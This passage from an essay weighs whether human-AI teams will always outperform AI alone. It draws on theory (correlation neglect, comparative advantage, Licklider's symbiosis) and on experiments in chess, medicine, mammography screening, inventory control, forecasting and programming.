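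It is hard to know in advance when to trust the human and when to trust the AI. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), Ferrario, Facchini and Durán observe that we can measure complementarity only once we know the right answers. Past success doesn't tell a doctor whether to trust herself or the AI about today's patient, and it may not last when the AI changes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the methods it tested couldn't reliably identify where human judgement was preferable, although the data showed a lot of room for improvement.

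The exception for certainty suggests that people can help by overruling the AI only when it makes an obvious mistake. Bishop's example of the soldier who can see that two children are holding toy guns fits this role. But this works only as long as the AI makes mistakes that are obvious to people, and only if people are right when they feel certain.

### When a useful human makes the team worse

People also misjudge how strongly an AI's agreement supports their own view. If a doctor and an AI have read the same X-ray, the AI's opinion partly repeats what she already knows, but she may treat it as independent confirmation. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect and calculate the loss it causes.

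They measure evidence by its precision, which is higher when the evidence is less noisy. Let *B* be the precision of the background knowledge that everyone shares, *H* that of the human's own evidence and *A* that of the AI's. Let *λ* be the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. If the task is to estimate a number, the average squared error of the AI alone is

1 / (*B* + *A*)

and that of a human who uses the AI's estimate but ignores the overlap is

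1 / (*B* + *H* + *A*) + 2*λA* / (*B* + *H* + *A*)²

The second term is the cost of the overlap. If *B* and *H* are equal, the formulas give these results:

| Share of the AI's evidence the human already has | AI alone wins once its evidence exceeds the human's by a factor of | Share of the human's evidence the AI still lacks at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 43% |
| 25% | 2.6 | 36% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 29% |
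| 75% | 1 | 25% |

The last column counts against Bishop's inference. In every row, the human still knows things that the AI doesn't, but any further improvement in the AI would make it perform better alone than with her. So even if a humanity gap is real, permanent and relevant to the task, the AI alone could still outperform the team.

This result assumes that people don't get better at using AI. Someone who allowed for the overlap perfectly would always improve on the AI as long as she knew something it didn't. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to notice the overlap and designing AI systems to predict what people miss. Both measures would help if they succeeded, but they might not, and Bishop's argument requires the team to outperform the AI always.

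### Finding answers that neither would have given

Choosing between two answers leaves out much of what people value in working together. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, compares teams with an imaginary judge who always picks the best of the members' answers. A team can beat this judge only by producing an answer that none of its members gave. For example, if a person estimates a 100-metre length at 90 metres and an AI estimates it at 104, their average of 97 is closer than either estimate. Similarly, a mathematician and an AI might together find a proof that neither would have found alone.

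This is a better argument for Bishop than anything about yes-or-no questions. But two AI systems can also average their estimates or discuss a proof, so he would have to show that a person is a better partner for an AI than another AI is. A person may be the better partner now, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. It's less clear that a person will always be more useful than a second, differently trained model.

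Ferrario also describes a 2022 result by Kate Donahue and colleagues. They divided a task into types of case and assumed that, on each type, the team's error rate lies between those of its two members. They showed that complementarity is then impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type. For Bishop's argument to work, there must therefore be some type of case on which people will always be better than the AI.

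If humans handle some cases better than the AI, and people can recognize those cases, the team can give them to the human. This seems to be the most defensible version of the humanity gap. But it gives people a lasting advantage only in those cases, which might be as limited as comforting someone who is grieving.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't show

Economists have a different reason for thinking people will stay useful. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 10 machine parts or write 10 reports, while a person can design a tenth of a part or write one report. The AI is a hundred times better at designing but only ten times better at writing, so the person has a comparative advantage in writing. Each report she writes saves the AI six minutes, in which it can design another part. She is therefore worth employing even though the AI is better at both jobs.

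The two of them produce slightly more than the AI does alone, but this does little to support Bishop, because the AI would produce just as much extra if its owner bought six more minutes of computing time. The AI would do better without her if it had to spend more than six minutes explaining each report and checking it. The argument also doesn't require a humanity gap, since she is worse than the AI at everything.

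Her pay in the example is also limited, because no employer would pay her more for an hour's work than six minutes of computing time costs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds the same thing for a whole economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the cost of the computing that could replace the workers, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. *Why I'm worried about job loss* replies to the writer Oks, who linked comparative advantage to whether people and AI together outproduce AI alone, by pointing out that we can't infer the number of jobs or their pay from comparative advantage.

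In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) describe a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with the opposite scores. A firm's output depends on its average score for each skill, and a weakness in either one limits the whole firm's output. Each specialist working alone has a combined score of 1.8, but an equal mix of coders and writers has a score of 5. An AI that scores 3 at both skills would therefore beat any of these people individually but lose to a coder and a writer working together.

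This advantage disappears once the AI scores more than 9 at both skills, because adding either specialist to a firm of AIs then lowers the firm's average in both. The specialists still keep their jobs in the version of the example where AI has just passed people at everything, including coordination. They accept lower wages and work in a small market alongside the AI firms. Imas and colleagues stress that this holds only near the threshold of superintelligence and that they don't consider what happens if the AI improves further.

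The result also depends on what people could get without working. In another version, people won't work for less than it costs to run a copy of the AI. As the AI systems get better at coordinating, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

### Symbiosis and merging with machines

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, the best-known early advocate of human-computer teams, didn't expect their advantage to last. He kept a record of his working day and reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers do this routine work while people set the goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results.

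Licklider accepted that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. He cited an estimate that machines alone could not do much thinking of military importance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop a partnership between humans and machines and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He still expected those years to be the most creative in human history. His view is easier to defend than Bishop's, because the partnership can be extremely valuable for decades even if machines alone eventually surpass it.

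Vinge saw the partnership between humans and AI as a way to reach the singularity. He called it intelligence amplification and thought it was probably an easier way to achieve superhuman intelligence than building an AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind. If he and Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines, are right, a human who always outperforms the AI alone by working with it could be the superintelligence.

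Step 3 of Bishop's argument doesn't follow from step 2. Suppose an AI's ability rises from 100 to 10,000 and a person working with it always adds 1. The team stays ahead of the AI, by 101 to 100 and then by 10,001 to 10,000, but an intelligence explosion has still happened. The person's share of the team's ability has fallen from about 1 percent to about 0.01 percent, and she may no longer understand enough of the work to direct it.

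Bishop could answer that humanity wouldn't have been left behind if a human were still part of the most powerful system. That may be true of the people who merge with machines or work in the best teams. But everyone else would face a system that could outthink them as thoroughly as Hawking's AI could, and its human part would make little difference to them.

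## What have experiments with human-AI teams found?

Bishop claims that a person working with an AI will always outperform the AI alone. Experiments can only show whether such teams do so now. Researchers have to measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well they do together. Many studies don't measure the AI alone, so they can show only augmentation, which means that people do better with the AI than without it. Bishop's claim requires complementarity, which means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

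### Chess

Chess is one of the oldest examples of people teaming up with AI. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, proposed that players compete with the help of computers, and he tried it in a 1998 match against Veselin Topalov in which each player had a computer beside him. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. The machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are a small sample, but they suggest that a strong AI makes the differences between people matter less.

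In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which people and computers could enter in any combination. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, lost to strong players with ordinary laptops. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they ran four chess programs on three computers and won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster and his highly rated partner, who also had computers. Some of the grandmasters they faced were rated about 1,000 points above them. Without computers, a player with that disadvantage should score about 3 points in 1,000 games.

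Kasparov concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The tournament is evidence of complementarity because computers also competed alone. The amateurs were much weaker at chess than their programs, but they were good at deciding which positions the programs should analyze more deeply. The evidence is limited because the final lasted only four games and the entrants used different hardware.

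Correspondence chess gives a longer record of people playing with computer help. Players have days to think about each move, and the rules allow them to use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he could still win games around 2017 by doing more research than his opponents. In one game, a published guide to the opening recommended a line that won a pawn. The programs of the time scored the extra pawn as an advantage, but the defender could block the position and draw. Edwards chose a different move, which led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the programs to find. In another game, he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move that he had prepared in advance and checked by computer.

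Edwards thinks this changed within about two years, when chess programs began to use neural networks to judge positions. He won the 32nd world correspondence championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. According to a discussion on the US Chess forum, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, nobody in the final except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games.

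The next final had 55 draws by November 2023. One player predicted that the only win might come from somebody miscopying a computer's move, and Williamson (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, added that a player might also withdraw. The tally later stood at 126 draws and no wins. Ten people shared the title.

A human can also make the team worse. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, warns players not to choose openings out of personal preference, because his own favourite defence with Black now risks a loss. He thinks people can still help somewhat when the pawns are locked and a plan takes dozens of moves. He tried this in the world final, but his plan would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

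People probably went on helping chess computers for about twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, and then largely stopped being useful. If the finalists' own skill still mattered much, some of them would presumably beat others. But all these draws don't quite prove that people now add nothing, because the championships have no computer-only entrants for comparison. Chess is also probably a draw if both sides play well enough, so a slightly better team may have no way to win.

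### A hundred experiments from 2020 to 2023

Chess is a single, unusually tidy game, but *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from many kinds of work. The researchers searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 separate results.

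To compare results on different scales, they used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores typically vary by about 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower.

The teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so there was augmentation on average. But they did worse than whichever member was better alone:

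| Results included | Team compared with its better member (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

One experiment clearly shows how a team's performance depends on whether the people or the AI are better at the task, because it used the same design for different tasks and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the team 69 percent, so the AI would have done better alone. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the team 90 percent, an example of complementarity, in which the team does better than either people or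 the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation may account for much of the difference. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. People may start from their own answer and usually use the advice to improve it somewhat. The advice raised their accuracy by 14 points with the hotel reviews and 9 points with the birds. They started ahead of the AI with the birds, so any improvement made the team more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. With the hotel reviews they started 18 points behind, so a 14-point gain still left them less accurate than the AI.

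The result for creative work is more encouraging for Bishop, but it comes from only 34 of the 370 results, and the true effect could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think teams may do well here because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts. They found that showing people explanations of the AI's answers, or its level of confidence, made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided a task in advance so that each member did the part it was better at. These teams did slightly better than either member alone (*g* = 0.22), but the uncertainty is too large to conclude anything.

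The results also varied much more than chance would explain, so the average of −0.23 covers very different situations. The analysis left out tasks that people or AI can't do alone, where working together might help most. The experiments mostly tested systems that are now old, and few used a language model as capable as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The analysis is good evidence that teams often fail to beat their better member, but weak evidence about how a person and a current language model work together.

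In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro expects newer systems to be better partners because people can draft and revise with them over several rounds, and later trials test that prediction.

### Doctors and patients using language models

In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. They randomly chose half of the doctors to have GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 percent when the researchers prompted it. So the trial found neither clear augmentation nor complementarity. One likely reason is that some doctors used GPT-4 like a search engine and didn't give it the whole case.

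In a second trial, published in 2025, the same group asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, a question that often has no single right answer. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, which is augmentation. But they scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the trial detected no benefit from adding the doctors.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. When the language models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Many of those consulting the models left out important details or didn't follow correct suggestions.

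The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because the models working alone received a complete and well-written description, whereas real patients have to notice and report their symptoms themselves. But the trial shows how much can be lost in the conversation between a person and an AI, even when the AI can answer correctly on its own, so good scores for an AI alone don't show that it will help the people who use it.

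Both trials with doctors used GPT-4, and the Oxford study used models from 2024. People have had more practice using language models since then. The trials also used written cases, which suit these models well, while a doctor at the bedside can see and examine the patient.

### Breast cancer screening

Screening trials are much larger and involve real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first estimated the risk of cancer, and usually one radiologist read the scan, or two if the risk was high. The software also marked suspicious areas.

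Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and it reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. These results are strong evidence of augmentation, but they can't be used to test for complementarity because no women had their scans read by AI alone.

An earlier Swedish study, which Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, did compare all three. Two radiologists and an AI each assessed the mammograms of about 55,600 women. If any of them flagged a scan, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then count how many cancers each combination of readers would have found:

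| Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The teams found more cancers than the AI or the two radiologists, but that doesn't by itself establish complementarity. One flag was enough to send a scan to discussion, so adding a reader could never reduce the number of cancers found. It could only add scans to discuss, and most flagged scans turn out not to show cancer. Radiologists also discussed the scans flagged in the "AI alone" row, so that result involved people too. Still, the result shows that a radiologist and an AI miss different cancers.

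### Seven clinical comparisons

The seven sets of clinical data that Campagner and colleagues used to test their theory had all three measurements. The clinicians first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. In five of the seven, the AI was simulated:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | simulated |
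| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | simulated |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | simulated |
| Inflammation in small-bowel videos | 78% | 81% | 80% | simulated |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | simulated |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | real |
| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | real |

All seven show augmentation, but only the last three in the table show complementarity. Those three include both studies of real AI systems. The other four used simulated advice, whose mistakes may not resemble a real system's. But the clinicians were also slightly better than the AI in both studies of real systems, so it is hard to tell whether complementarity appeared because the real systems gave more useful advice or because they were easier to outperform.

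The clinicians' final answers also benefited from a second look. In the colitis study, the team got 70 more answers right than the clinicians had alone, out of more than 4,300. The final answer was right in 52 cases where both the clinician and the AI had been wrong, and wrong in 15 where both had been right. That is a net gain of 37, more than half of the improvement. Even a wrong answer from the AI may have prompted some clinicians to think again. But some might have changed their minds without any AI, and the study had no group that reviewed the cases twice without it.

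### Running a warehouse

The best recent evidence for complementarity comes from business. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a game in which they ordered stock for a shop over many periods. Players had to order enough to avoid losing sales without paying to store too much unsold stock. The products and demand came from real data, and the researchers registered their predictions before the experiment.

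Everyone had the help of a standard ordering algorithm, which estimates demand from past sales. Each participant played up to three rounds, in which the researchers varied how a language model was involved. The scores measure profit on a common scale:

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the algorithm | 0.482 |
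| Language model, with a person giving guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the algorithm and the language model | 0.534 |

The last team did about 10 percent better than its better member, even though the AI was slightly ahead of the average person. People who approved or changed each order improved the result, while people who only gave occasional guidance didn't.

Baek and colleagues point out that a higher average with AI doesn't prove that anyone beat both the AI and their own solo score. Suppose half of the people score 0.4 alone, the other half score 0.6, and the AI scores 0.5. If the weaker people copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average score with AI is 0.55. That is higher than the 0.5 that the AI and the average person each score alone, but each person has only matched the better of their own solo score and the AI's.

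No participant played the same round both with and without the language model, so the researchers couldn't directly measure how many people did better with the AI than either they or it would have done alone. But they could work out the smallest share who must have. Suppose, for example, that the better of a person's own score and the AI's is below some level for 80 percent of people, but only 40 percent of people working with the AI score below it. At least 40 percent must then have done better with the AI than either would have alone. Across the three rounds, the minimum share was between 30 and 60 percent. The average gain per person was clear in only one round and slightly negative in another, so some people must have done worse with the AI than the better of the two would have done alone.

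People helped partly by noticing lost deliveries. In one round, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as on the way and so recommended ordering too little. The language model sometimes detected this, and people corrected it when it followed the algorithm instead.

This is useful, but it doesn't seem to need a faculty that computers lack, since the language model could already do it some of the time. Baek and colleagues say that people and language models added the same kind of judgement but missed different things. The part of the study without people used fast, inexpensive models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model might catch more of the lost orders. A second model checking the first might also catch more, though the researchers didn't test that.

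### Forecasting and programming

Forecasts should be easy to test because they can be scored against what actually happens. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six events. Those who could consult a language model were roughly a quarter more accurate than those who had only a much weaker one. A version instructed to be overconfident helped about as much as one instructed to follow good forecasting practice, so it isn't clear why the advice helped.

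In 2025 researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater tested complementarity by combining their AI forecaster's predictions with prices on prediction markets, which reflect the views of many traders. The markets were more accurate than the AI, but a weighted average of the two was more accurate than either alone. A fixed formula combined the forecasts, so nobody had to decide when to trust the AI. Some traders presumably use AI too, so the market isn't a purely human baseline.

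Programming is one of the most common uses of AI, but trials of AI in programming rarely test the AI working alone. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys on this subject.

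METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study were now about 18 percent faster with AI, while new recruits were about 4 percent faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. METR thought the estimates understated the benefit, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. So the tools had probably gone from slowing these programmers down to speeding them up, which is augmentation. Neither study shows how the AI would have done without the programmers.

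### Does the human contribution shrink as AI improves?

In decision tasks, teams usually fall furthest behind the AI when the AI is much better than the people. The table of clinical studies fits this pattern. Where the AI was 3 or 4 points better than the clinicians, the team finished 1 to 3 points behind the AI, and where it was 10 or 11 points better, the team finished 4 or 5 points behind. If people keep making the final decision in the same way, more teams should do worse than the AI alone as AI improves.

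But the freestyle tournament and the inventory game show that people can improve on an AI that is better than they are. They did so by choosing what the machine should examine or by catching a particular kind of mistake, which are different skills from being good at the task itself. Teams may also improve as people learn to work with AI and designers give them better ways to do it.

To separate these effects, researchers would have to give similar people the same tasks with a series of increasingly capable AI systems, and also test each system alone. Chess comes closest to providing this evidence, although the best recent data include no computer-only entrants. Comparing separate trials is less reliable because the tasks, people and instructions differ as well as the AI.

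There is the least evidence on long projects, where people might contribute most by choosing the goal or noticing that a plan has gone wrong. As described earlier, people had to step in during many of the longer research tasks that AI agents completed at OpenAI. This suggests the people were useful, but nobody has published a trial that repeats the same projects with and without them. Trials also take a year or more to run and publish, so even the newest tend to describe AI systems that companies have since replaced.

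Working with AI may also change the people on the team. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth of the kind that can become cancerous in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterwards. This doesn't prove that using AI made the doctors less skilled, because the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. If it did, people's contribution to a team could shrink even when the AI stays the same.
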